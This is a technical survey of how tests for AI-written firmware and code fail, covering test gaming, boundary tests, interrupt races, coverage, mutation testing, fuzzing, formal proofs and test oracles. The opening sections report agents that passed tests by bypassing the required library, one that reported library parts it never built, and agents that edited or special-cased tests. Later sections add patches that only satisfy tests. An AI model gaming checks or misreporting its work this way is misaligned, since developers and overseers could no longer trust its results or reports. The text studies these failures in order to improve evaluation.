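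Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild a web table as a reusable library. The 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests during development, but saw only their names and whether they passed. Eleven of these 12 agents ran the tests, and each scored 221 or 222. Agents without access to the tests scored between 148 and 189.

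In 7 of the 11 high-scoring runs, at least one of the table's four main functions worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demonstration page. The library's own version was unused or missing. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling library code. In one run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed with the library's resizing function switched off. In another, where the page did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed. One agent delivered no library, although its final report listed the parts of one.

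The tests were correct, and a proper library would have passed them all, but they couldn't detect whether the library was in use. Firmware tests have similar gaps. A task may require a sensor driver that other programs can reuse, but a test that checks only the display will also pass a program that bypasses the driver.

Agents sometimes pass tests in ways that clearly violate their instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests so that they contradicted the task description. Agents were told to follow the description, so they could pass only by disobeying, for example by changing the tests or writing code that recognised them. On one set of these tasks, based on real software projects, the models' average pass rate was 33% with a single submission and 38% when agents could resubmit after feedback. These models date from 2025, so current rates may be quite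 different.

Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero but also lowered performance on the normal tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance and stopped the direct tampering, though not the other methods. Strict prompts also helped.

Test results returned to the model can reveal what a hidden test checks. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a test whose failure message could reveal the exact expected text. A firmware test that reports "expected 31 °C" has the same flaw. Returning only pass or fail reveals less, and limiting submissions restricts how often the model can get even that feedback.

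A more thorough solution is to guide the repair with one set of tests and judge the result with another, as Zhao and colleagues do. García-Carrasco and colleagues used the same hidden tests for both in their last two conditions. Some of the extra passes in those conditions may come from programs fitted to the tests, and checking this would require a further set of tests.

Separate tests make the verdict more reliable, but they don't help the agent find faults that its own tests miss. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed hidden ones. In one group of 55 cases, the first version passed all the visible tests, so the repair loop changed nothing, and more rounds would not have helped. Five of these programs failed the hidden tests.

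Zhong and colleagues also let agents stop by reporting that the task seemed wrong and asking for a human. With this option, GPT-5 got around the contradictory tests in 9% of cases instead of 54%, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option could also help when the tests don't contradict the specification but the specification is ambiguous, as the tank's is about what happens after a malformed message. An agent that can ask doesn't have to guess which reading the hidden test uses.

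## Inputs, event orders and timings that the tests leave out

Even when every test is correct, a program can pass them all and still be wrong, because a handful of tests covers very few of the situations a device will encounter. Some of the agents described above tried only ordinary inputs and then submitted broken programs. Carefully written hidden tests can leave similar gaps.

### A counter that passes all four tests

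EmbedBench's button counter adds 3 at each press and is tested after 1, 2, 3 and 20 presses. After *n* presses, the display should show the last digit of 3*n*. Xu and colleagues added the 20-press case to cover long sequences and edge conditions.

Suppose a model writes a counter that goes back to 0 whenever it would pass 9:

| Presses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
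| Correct display | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Faulty display | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The faulty version passes all four tests, which check the display after 1, 2, 3 and 20 presses. Its display repeats every 4 presses and the correct one repeats every 10, so both are back at 0 after 20. Testing any other number of presses up to 20 would have exposed the fault.

This assumes that each test checks only the final display. A test that checked the display after each of the 20 presses would fail the faulty program at the fourth press. Xu and colleagues describe checking the number "after the push button has been pressed a specified number of times", which suggests that only the final display is checked.

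Some faults appear much later. If a program keeps the running total in an 8-bit variable, the total reaches 255 after 85 presses and wraps around to 2 at the next one, so the display shows 2 instead of 8. The task description gives no reason to try 86 presses, so a tester has to think about how a program might store the total.

### Deriving tests for the tank controller

If the tank's level is a whole number from 0 to 100, there are more than ten billion possible sequences of five readings. Testers usually write boundary tests, which use values on either side of each point where the correct behaviour changes, because a program that uses "at most 30" instead of "below 30" is wrong only when the level is exactly 30.

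The tank's rules change between 29 and 30 and between 80 and 81. At 30 the pump has to keep its previous state, so the test must reach 30 with the pump off. Otherwise it can't distinguish a program that leaves the pump alone from one that turns it on. Six messages cover both thresholds, the middle band from each side and one malformed message:

| Message | Correct pump state | A program that fails here |
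|---|---|---|
| SENSE LEVEL 29 | on | turns on only at lower levels |
| SENSE LEVEL 80 | on | turns off at 80, or always in the middle band |
| SENSE LEVEL 81 | off | turns off only at higher levels |
| SENSE LEVEL 30 | off | turns on at 30, or always in the middle band |
| SENSE LEVEL 29 | on | never restarts the pump |
| SENSE LEVEL abc | off | ignores the bad message, or reads it as 0 |

A hidden check by García-Carrasco and colleagues tests that a running pump stays on in the middle band. If this were the only check, a program that runs the pump at every level up to 80 would pass, but that program fails on the fourth message.

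The malformed message has to arrive while the pump is on, or a program that ignores it would pass. The test can also reveal the more dangerous mistake of relying on the standard C function `atoi`, which converts "abc" to 0, so the program treats the tank as empty and keeps pumping. `atoi` converts "25x" to 25, so "25x" is a useful second case. The simulated tank can also send FAULT SENSOR_TIMEOUT. A controller that recognises only SENSE messages should treat this as malformed and turn the pump off.

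The timeout needs a test on each side of 1000 ms. If the last message was SENSE LEVEL 25, the pump should still be on after 900 ms of silence and off after 1100 ms. Checking at 1000 and 1001 ms would reject good programs, because at 115,200 baud the message takes about 1.3 ms to arrive, and the firmware may check its timer only every few milliseconds. The description should state how late the pump may stop, and the test should allow that delay.

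Another test is needed to check what restarts the timer. If the controller receives 25 at 0 ms and 55 at 600 ms, the pump should still be on at 1200 ms because the last valid data is 600 ms old. A program that restarts its timer only when it switches the pump on or off will turn the pump off at 1000 ms.

A 32-bit millisecond counter overflows to 0 after about 49.7 days, which a short test won't reach. If a program computes "last message plus 1000" shortly before then, the result is a very small number, so the deadline appears to have passed and the program stops the pump. Subtracting the time of the last message from the current time avoids this, because unsigned subtraction still gives the right difference across the overflow. The quickest way to test this is to start the simulated counter just below its maximum.

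The harder control tasks also depend on the order of events. The pressure vessel's controller must keep the vent open until it has valid readings from both the pressure sensor and the door sensor, so a test should try each sensor's reading arriving first. The filter tank's controller must read three clear samples in a row and then wait at least 400 ms before it opens the drain. If the water turns cloudy during that wait, filtering must restart and the count of clear samples must go back to zero. A program may restart filtering without resetting the count, and then a single clear sample is enough to end filtering again. A test will detect this error only if it sends a cloudy reading within those 400 ms and then a clear one.

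### An interrupt between two bytes

Some faults depend on timing much finer than a test script normally controls. An 8-bit microcontroller handles one byte at a time, so it needs two instructions to read a two-byte counter. Suppose a timer interrupt adds 1 to such a counter every millisecond, and the main program reads the counter to measure elapsed time.

The counter is at 255, or 00 FF in hexadecimal. The main program reads the low byte, FF. Before it reads the high byte, the interrupt handler runs and raises the counter to 256, or 01 00. The main program then reads the high byte, 01, and combines it with the old low byte. The result is 01 FF, or 511, although the counter was never higher than 256.

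In a tank controller on such a chip, this error would make the last message look about a quarter of a second older than it is. If the message is really 800 ms old, the program calculates an age of more than 1000 ms and stops the pump. The pump then stays off if the next level is in the middle band.

The fault is rare because two things have to coincide. An AVR chip typically needs two clock cycles to load a byte from memory and finishes the current instruction before it handles an interrupt. The timer therefore has to fire in a window of about two cycles. At 16 MHz, a millisecond has 16,000 cycles, so the chance for any one read is 2 in 16,000, or 1 in 8,000. The increment also has to carry from the low byte into the high one, which happens once in 256 increments. Together these give

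1/8,000 × 1/256 = 1/2,048,000

or roughly one corrupted read in two million. At 1,000 reads per second, that is one every 2,048 seconds, or about every 34 minutes. A ten-second test would include a corrupted read about 0.5% of the time, and it would fail only if the wrong value also changed an output that the test checks.

The calculation assumes that the reads fall at random moments relative to the timer. But a main loop that runs once per millisecond may be triggered by the same timer. The read then happens at the same point in every millisecond, and the fault either never occurs or occurs at every carry, about four times a second. A small change elsewhere in the program can shift the read into or out of the window. The size of the window also depends on the instructions the compiler chooses.

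The usual fix is to disable interrupts for the few cycles that the two reads take. Alternatively, the program can read the counter until it gets the same value twice in a row.

### Why repeating the run doesn't help

A deterministic simulation gives the same result every time. If the interrupt misses the two-cycle window on the first run, it will miss it on the next thousand, so the extra runs add no evidence. García-Carrasco and colleagues designed their simulated tanks so that identical inputs produce identical traces. They ran each condition three times to measure variation in what the agent wrote, the only thing that could differ between runs.

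A tester has to change something to learn anything new about a finished program. The simplest change is to move each button press or message by a random number of clock cycles. Recording the random seed lets anyone replay a failure exactly.

Random shifts still need many attempts to hit a two-cycle window. An emulator can pause the chip after any instruction, so the tester can try each interrupt position in turn instead. The tester sets the counter to 255, runs the function that reads it, and triggers the timer interrupt after the first instruction. The next run triggers it after the second, and so on. A function of 50 instructions needs about 50 very short runs, one of which is certain to put the interrupt between the two loads. The test can then compare the value the program read with the real counter and fail if they differ by more than 1.

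A test can find this fault only if it runs the program compiled for the chip. LEMIX, the fuzzing system described earlier, can't find it because LEMIX recompiles the firmware for a PC, which reads both bytes in one instruction.

### What coverage measures

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. Line coverage (also called statement coverage) is the share of lines that at least one test ran. Branch coverage is stricter and requires each decision to come out both true and false.

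The faulty counter shows how little either of them guarantees. Its main code might be:

`count = count + 3; if (count > 9) count = 0;`

The 20-press test runs both statements, and the condition is true on some presses and false on others, so line and branch coverage are 100%. The correct version, `count = (count + 3) % 10`, has no branches, so a single press covers it completely.

Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If a tank controller has no timeout, there is no timeout line for the tests to miss.

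A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), applies to decisions that combine several conditions. It requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Aviation authorities expect it for the most critical flight software. Suppose the tank controller turns the pump off if a message is malformed or the data is too old. Two tests are enough for branch coverage, one with good data and one with a malformed message, so nobody has to try the timeout. MC/DC needs three:

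| Malformed message | Data too old | Turn the pump off |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |

Rows 1 and 2 differ only in the first condition, and rows 1 and 3 differ only in the second. MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* independent conditions, so ten conditions can take as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to try every combination. But if the third test waited 20 seconds, a program with a limit of 10,000 ms instead of 1,000 ms would still pass. MC/DC requires a test of the timeout, but checking the timeout's length also requires a boundary test.

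### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect mistakes. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing + with −, and runs the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. A mutant is "killed" if a test gives a different result on it than on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave exactly like the original.

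For the correct counter, a typical mutation tool might replace + with − or change a constant by 1. EmbedBench's four tests detect all of these changes. With 9 in place of 10, for example, the display shows 0 after three presses, and with 11 it shows 5 after twenty. But replacing the 10 with 12 produces 3, 6, 9, 0, the same sequence as the faulty counter, and the tests miss it. A tool that never tries 12 could therefore give the tests a perfect score.

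A language model can search for such mutants directly. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes giving a model the problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asking for a wrong program that still passes them. A stronger set of hidden tests then confirms that the program is wrong. For the counter, this could produce the version that resets to 0, and the tester would know to add a test with four presses.

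Mutation scores for recent test suites show that tests can miss faults even when coverage is high. The tests in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) cover 96.7% of lines and 94.8% of branches, but kill 86.1% of mutants. Some of the surviving mutants can't be killed because their changes have no visible effect. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) report mutation scores of 82.6% for their complete test suite and 74.8% for the hidden tests that decide the grades, so about a quarter of the mutants would pass the benchmark's final check.

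Researchers disagree about how well these measures predict the detection of real faults. *Who Verifies the Builder* (2026) reviews earlier work and calls mutation testing a stronger predictor than coverage, which correlates poorly with fault detection once the number of tests is held constant. Most of that evidence comes from mistakes made by people.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, tested the same idea on mistakes made by language models. Five models wrote 233,300 Python programs from ordinary and deliberately flawed task descriptions, and 73,785 were faulty. Many of the faults were obvious, and about 16% of the faulty programs failed more than 99% of the tests. Hamidi and colleagues kept only faults that fewer than a quarter of the tests triggered, then took the hardest to trigger for each task, which left 6,066.

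They then drew small sets of model-written tests that matched the full pool's line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score, 100 times for each fault and measure. A test "triggers" a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one:

| Tests chosen for | Faults triggered |
|---|---|
| Line coverage | 32.9% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% |

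Hamidi and colleagues write in their abstract that mutation testing slightly outperforms the other two, but these averages put it last. The averages give the smallest benchmark, with 91 faults, as much weight as the largest, with 3,925. Counting every fault equally gives about 37%, 44% and 40%, so branch coverage still comes first. Tests chosen by any of the three measures missed well over half of the hard faults, and choosing tests this way was little better than choosing them at random.

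The tests detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, because even when an input triggered a fault, the test's expected result was usually wrong. These are the hardest faults from small Python programs, so the percentages don't apply to firmware, but they do show that full coverage is a poor reason to accept a generated program.

### When nothing fails in *n* tests

Random tests allow a statement about how often a program might fail. Let *p* be the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen input. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with *n* passes, at 95% confidence, set this to 5%:

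(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 random tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1%. If it were higher, 300 passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. With four tests, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53%, so a program that passes all four could still fail on half of all inputs.

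Random tests would very likely have caught the counter's fault, which the four press counts chosen by people missed. The counter shows the wrong digit for 16 of the 20 press counts from 1 to 20, so four counts picked at random would all miss the fault only 0.16% of the time.

For the two-byte counter, the same formula requires about 6.1 million clean reads to show that fewer than one in two million is corrupted. At 1,000 reads per second, this takes 1 hour and 42 minutes.

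The 3/*n* rule depends on several assumptions:

- The test inputs occur about as often as they will in real use. A million random levels between 40 and 70 say nothing about the thresholds.
- The tests are independent, which repeats of a deterministic run are not.
- The tests notice every failure.
- The program stays the same. If a test fails and a model repairs the code, the count starts again from zero, and a fresh set of inputs is needed because the model may have fitted the repair to the old ones.

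The rule also shows why testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Showing that a device fails dangerously less than once per million hours takes three million hours without such a failure, or about 340 years. A thousand emulators could split those hours into 125 days of simulated time each, but only if each one runs different inputs and timings.

### Fuzzing generated firmware

*Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (Abtahi and Azim, 2025) describes a fuzzing pipeline for generated firmware. GPT-4 writes tasks for FreeRTOS, a small real-time operating system, including one that reads a sensor and one that handles simple network messages. The firmware runs in QEMU while a script sends it random and malformed data. The system then searches the log for the word "overflow" and for missed deadlines and freezes, and passes what it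 finds to GPT-4 for a patch.

Checking the log in this way can find a frozen program, because the output stops. It can find a missed deadline if the firmware measures its own timing and prints a warning, and an overflow only if the firmware detects and reports it. If a message overruns its buffer and overwrites the next variable, the log may contain no sign of it. A controller that runs the pump at level 81 also leaves no trace, since nothing in the log counts as an error.

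Abtahi and Azim report that the pipeline fixed 92.4% of the vulnerabilities with specialised agents and 67.3% without them. Both figures are shares of the vulnerabilities the system identified, so a fault that never reached the log doesn't lower them. The paper also gives a "security coverage index" of 0.87, which is supposed to include fuzzing coverage. But they leave coverage instrumentation to future work, so it is unclear how they measured that part.

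The pipeline repairs race conditions by adding mutexes, locks that make one task wait until another has finished with shared data. A mutex wouldn't fix the two-byte counter, because the interrupt handler pauses the main program and would wait forever if the main program held the lock.

Purely random data also rarely gets far into a program. The chance that 12 random bytes spell "SENSE LEVEL " is about 1 in 8 × 10²⁸, so nearly every message would test only the code that rejects bad input. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and generates variations of it. Starting from valid messages also helps.

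Fuzzing for wrong behaviour requires a rule that the program must obey for every input. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, which break the implicit rules of how a program should work, rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. For the counter, a suitable rule is that every press must add 3 to the displayed digit, dropping any tens. The faulty version breaks this rule at the fourth press. For the tank, the pump must never be on when the last valid level was above 80.

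Language models can propose such rules. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent that infers rules a piece of code should always satisfy and tests the code against them on generated inputs. It found bugs in widely used Python packages, including NumPy and Pandas. For firmware, a person should still compare the proposed rules with the specification, because an agent that infers them from faulty code may turn the fault into a rule.

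Models can also look for faults by reading the code. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared a fuzzer with a system based on a language model on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Over six months, the model-based system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. In a separate experiment, the overlap was nearer 60%. Each method still found many bugs that the other missed, and Groß recommends using both. V8 is far larger than most firmware, so the proportions may be different for firmware.

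When a fuzzer finds a failing input, the repaired program should be tested on many variations of that input as well as the original. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 repair six serious vulnerabilities. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths through the code, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause.

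### Model checking and proof

Bounded model checking covers all inputs up to a fixed number of steps, such as five messages to the tank controller, each with any possible content. A tool such as CBMC, which works on C code, translates the program and a rule it must follow into one logical formula. A solver then either finds a sequence of inputs that breaks the rule or shows that no sequence of that length does.

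A model checker would find the fault in the counter with a limit of four presses, but would report no fault with a limit of three. The two-byte read is harder to check because C source code shows it as a single operation. The checker would have to work on the chip's machine instructions and allow the interrupt to occur between any two of them.

A formal proof can remove the limit on the number of steps. Such a proof used to take experts years for most real programs, which ruled it out for ordinary firmware. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

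The project started from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test calls a library with generated data and reports a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. A fuzzer can try only a tiny part of those inputs. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

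The proofs work on compiled code, which is an advantage for firmware because they cover what the processor executes, but their other conditions fit firmware less well. They treat each program as single-threaded and uninterrupted, so they don't cover a fault like the two-byte read. They also assume a model of Linux, which most microcontrollers don't run, and a program that eventually exits, while firmware usually runs in an endless loop.

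Developers could still prove much of a controller's decision logic this way. For example, they could put the tank's rules into a small test program and assert that the pump is off whenever the last valid level was above 80. A proof that this assertion never fails would cover every sequence of messages up to the size limit. The interrupts, registers and wiring would need separate checks.

Formal models can help with the order of events too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Opus 5.5 wrote formal descriptions of a software kit for building agents, some of them in TLA+, a language often used to check systems in which several things happen at once. This led to 16 sets of corrections, some for race conditions. A developer can also use such a description when fuzzing firmware, by feeding the same messages to both and comparing the outputs.

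Tolmach and Klaus stress that a proof applies only to the model and specification behind it. Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* but warns that verified systems can still have bugs. For example, someone could prove that the button counter always shows a single digit and always goes up by 3 unless that would take it past 9. Both statements are true of the correct counter and of the faulty one that goes back to 0.

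## Tests that expect the wrong result

A test can apply the right input and still give the wrong verdict because its expected result is wrong. This was the main weakness of the model-written tests that Hamidi and colleagues examined, which triggered far more faults than they detected.

### Where the right answer comes from

The TMP36 temperature sensor, which appeared earlier, puts out 0.5 volts at 0 °C and another 10 millivolts for each degree above that. To recover the temperature, the firmware has to subtract the offset and then divide:

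temperature = (*V* − 0.5) / 0.01

Suppose a temperature sensor's datasheet gives the temperature in °C as (*V* − 0.5) / 0.01, so 0.75 volts means 25 °C. A model omits the offset and writes *V* / 0.01, so the program shows 75. A developer then asks the model to write a test for the program. The model takes the expected value from the code, so the test expects 75 at 0.75 volts. The program passes, although the correct value according to the datasheet is 25.

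The mistake is easy to make, because the LM35, a similar sensor, has no offset. It is also easy to overlook, because 75 is a comfortable room temperature in Fahrenheit. Testing more inputs wouldn't reveal it, since the program's result is 50 degrees too high at every voltage, and so is any expected result derived from its code.

A test needs a source for the right answer that doesn't share the program's mistakes. Testers call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models write oracles or act as oracles themselves. They asked what a tester could point to when defending a verdict, and distinguished seven sources. For the thermometer, these might be:

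| Source | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification | the datasheet's formula | the specification is wrong or unclear |
| The current code or its tests | what the program shows now | the code already has the fault |
| An earlier version | what last month's program showed | the fault is older than that |
| A separate program | a published TMP36 library | both programs have the same fault |
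| The model's own knowledge | what the model learned about the TMP36 | it confuses the TMP36 with the LM35 |
| A person's judgement | an engineer who finds 75 °C absurd | the wrong value looks plausible |
| General signs of failure | a crash or garbled text | the program runs and shows a wrong number |

In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle didn't use a specification. Seventeen studies relied mainly on the current code or its tests. This approach can catch later changes but not existing faults. Another 17 relied mainly on the model's own knowledge, which may work for the TMP36, whose formula appears in many tutorials, but is riskier for a sensor that few people have written about. Only six studies dealt with embedded or industrial control software.

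### Four kinds of test

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) sort tests by running each one on a faulty program and on the corrected version. The last column shows what a test of each kind might expect from the thermometer at 0.75 volts.

| Kind of test | Faulty program | Corrected program | Expected display |
|---|---|---|---|
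| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 25 |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 75 |
| Weak | passes | passes | any number |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 77, the temperature in Fahrenheit |

Which kind a test belongs to depends on the fault as well as the test. A test that expects 25 at this voltage reveals the missing offset, but it is weak against a program that always shows 25, which would pass it.

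Fault-enforcing tests do the most harm. The test that expects 75 rejects every correct program, so *f* in the formula for the false acceptance share is 1 and everything the test accepts is broken. In a repair loop, an agent that has written the correct formula gets a failure message and may delete the offset to make the test pass. If a developer later fixes the fault, the test fails and the fix looks like a new mistake.

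### How often generated tests enforce a fault

Charoosaei and colleagues measured this on 145 accepted code changes from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. They injected faults by making small edits to the changed code, as in mutation testing. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model that saw both versions could write a test that detected it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one. This gave 16,416 tests:

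| Project | Revealing | Enforcing | Weak | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 2.6% | 16.9% | 64.6% | 15.9% |
| Qiskit | 2.4% | 8.4% | 69.5% | 19.7% |
| pandas | 4.8% | 16.9% | 41.4% | 37.0% |

In each project, tests that enforced the fault were at least three times as common as tests that revealed it. In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error, and the generated test required that error. Between 37% and 57% of the enforcing tests expected an error of some kind.

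Part of the cause is that tools for this job commonly keep a test only if it passes on the current code. When a test fails, the model sees the failure and revises the test, for up to six rounds in this study. If a thermometer test expects 25 and the program shows 75, the easiest revision is to change the expected value to 75.

A fault-revealing test fails on the faulty code by definition, so the rule can let through only weak and fault-enforcing tests. The table includes fault-revealing tests because Charoosaei and colleagues kept the tests that still failed after the last round. An ordinary tool would have discarded them. Of the tests such a tool would have kept, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforced the fault.

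Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools should report a failing test as a possible fault in the code. Between 11% and 14% of the failing tests revealed the fault and the rest were invalid, so a developer would have to examine seven to nine failures to find one that revealed a real fault. The tested code had deliberately injected faults, which most code doesn't, so the percentage would probably be lower in normal use.

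Developers have no reason to look at a test that passes, so tests that enforce a fault may survive as a project develops. Charoosaei and colleagues checked this by putting each fault back into later versions of the code and rerunning its test. Between 83% and 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end of the history, after up to 49 further changes. Almost all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the lines that contained the fault. Where the fault could still be put back, at least 99.5% of the tests still enforced it, so the 83–91% figure mostly measures how often those lines stayed the same.

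The projects' own tests later caught the fault for 36% of the enforcing tests in SciPy, but for only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

These rates come from Python library code and may not carry over to firmware. The faults were artificial, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, had to infer the intended behaviour from the code, whereas a firmware developer usually also has a task description and a datasheet. But the acceptance rule would have the same effect in any language, because a test that must pass on faulty code can't reveal the fault.

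### What the model sees when it writes the test

Models tended to judge assertions by what the code did, even before tools added an acceptance rule. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed four models Java code and a test, and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. DeepSeek V3 accepted 55% of correct assertions when the code was also correct, but 39% when the code had a fault. The other three models' rates fell by 7 to 14 percentage points.

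Descriptive names helped the models work out what the code was meant to do. Replacing the names of tests and variables with labels such as "test0" and "var1" lowered accuracy by up to 15 points. A firmware variable called `celsius` might therefore lead to a better test than one called `x`.

Newer models have the same tendency. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write Python programs. For each task, they kept the faulty program that was hardest to catch, after discarding any that failed more than half of the reference tests. When the model then wrote tests from the task description alone, they detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code.

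Giving the model the description as well as the code raised fault detection by only 1.9 points over the code alone. Hiding the code and giving it only the description raised detection by a further 13.2 points. Asking the model to summarise the code, reason step by step or check its own tests didn't close the gap. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked its own tests, it wrote nearly twice as many as it did from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults.

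Tests written from the description, without the code, detected more faults than the others, even though they often triggered fewer. This suggests that hiding the code improved the tests' expected results rather than their inputs. A developer who wants tests from the same model that wrote the firmware would therefore do better to open a new session and provide only the requirements. Even then, the tests in this study missed three out of four faults.

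Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, removed the question of inputs altogether. They took tests that were known to expose 36 real bugs in Java projects, deleted the assertions, and had GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder write new ones. The paper gives the share of tests that compiled, failed on the faulty code and passed on the fixed code. If all these shares refer to the same set of attempts, they determine how many tests there were of each kind:

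| What the model saw | Revealing | Enforcing | Weak | Invalid | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test without assertions | 40.7% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 7.0% | 50.6% |
| Also the faulty method | 40.4% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 12.7% | 40.8% |
| Also the whole faulty class | 53.6% | 0.9% | 4.5% | 17.2% | 23.7% |

Hardly any of these tests enforced the fault. The models didn't have to keep revising their assertions until the faulty code passed, which supports the view that the acceptance rule causes much of the problem in the Python libraries. The known inputs and the tests' descriptive names probably helped too. Tests that compiled but were wrong were most often invalid, so a developer would at least have seen them fail.

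Showing the model more code seems to help here, but mainly because more of the tests compiled. Of the tests that compiled, 83% revealed the fault when the model saw no code, 68% when it saw the faulty method and 70% when it saw the class. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tests that compile without any code may belong to easier bugs, but it agrees with what Konstantinou and colleagues found in 2026.

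Some researchers start from a plain-language requirement instead of the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) took ten real bugs from a Java library and turned each fix into a short requirement. Five models were given the requirement and the names and types needed for their code to compile, but not the library's code, and wrote programs that calculate the expected result. On average, results from the best model, DeepSeek-V3, matched the researchers' own reading of the requirement in 89% of test cases, compared with 66% for the weakest, Mistral-7B.

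Four of the five models agreed with the requirement more often than with the library's actual behaviour, but only by two or three percentage points. All five models were perfect on one bug, but none could handle another that involved counting digits to choose a number type. Ten bugs from one library are enough to show that the approach can work, but not how often it would work for firmware. If one in nine expected results were wrong, they would still cause plenty of trouble in a real test suite.

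### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests with wrong expected results also reject programs that work. At 25 °C, the TMP36 outputs 0.75 volts, which the Arduino Mega reads as 153. That reading converts back to 0.747 volts, or 24.7 °C, which a program that drops the decimals shows as 24. A test that requires exactly 25 rejects both results, even though the converter's steps are about half a degree apart. Allowing one degree on either side accepts both and still rejects 75. The task description should state this tolerance.

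Timing causes similar problems. Suppose the description requires the display to update after a button press but doesn't say how soon. A test that checks the display after 100 ms will reject a program that refreshes it every 250 ms, although most users would be happy with either delay.

A tester can also expect the wrong result after reading one requirement and missing the next. In the heated chamber of García-Carrasco and colleagues, the heater has to keep its previous state between 47 and 52 °C, except that it switches off early when the temperature is rising above 50 °C. A tester who misses this exception will expect the heater to stay on when the temperature is 51 °C and rising, and the test will reject every correct controller. The task description prevents this mistake by stating that turning the heater off early is not a fault.

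Other tests depend on how the program is written. For example, a test may check for a function called `read_temperature` when the description doesn't specify that name. The hidden checks of García-Carrasco and colleagues test the controller's behaviour, such as the commands it sends, rather than the names of its internal functions.

An overly strict test makes models look worse than they are and wastes the time of anyone who tries to repair a program that already works. An agent may also add odd code, such as a special delay, just to pass the test, and that code can introduce a real fault.

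### Finding bad tests by trying the task

Someone who writes a test may not notice that it is too strict, because their own program passes. When Zhao and colleagues create a task, a single agent writes the description, the circuit, the hidden test and a reference program that passes the test. If the test enforces a deadline that the agent left out of the description, the reference program will probably meet it anyway.

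Zhao and colleagues give the trial solvers, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.6, only the public description and access to the simulator. In the display example, a solver might write the program that refreshes every 250 ms and fail the hidden test. The agent that decides what was at fault then inspects a record of the run. Because the description doesn't include the 100 ms deadline, the agent has to add it or relax the test.

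Of the 58 corrections on the first platform, 52 were to the tests, an average of two for each of the trial's 26 tasks. These corrections were needed even though a model from a different company had already reviewed each test and the reference program had passed it.

Some of the corrections relaxed timing limits that were too strict, and others tightened checks that a program could pass with a fixed or outdated value. Trial solving is better suited to finding tests that are too strict, because a solver's failure leads to an inspection. If a solver passes, the task counts as verified, so a broken program that passes a loose test goes unnoticed. An agent presumably found the loose checks while looking into some other failure.

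The process also depends on the agent that assigns blame, GPT-6.1 Sol, which had written the tests too. If it misread a datasheet when writing a test, it could misread it again when judging the solver and conclude that a correct program was wrong. It could also weaken a good test to suit a faulty program.

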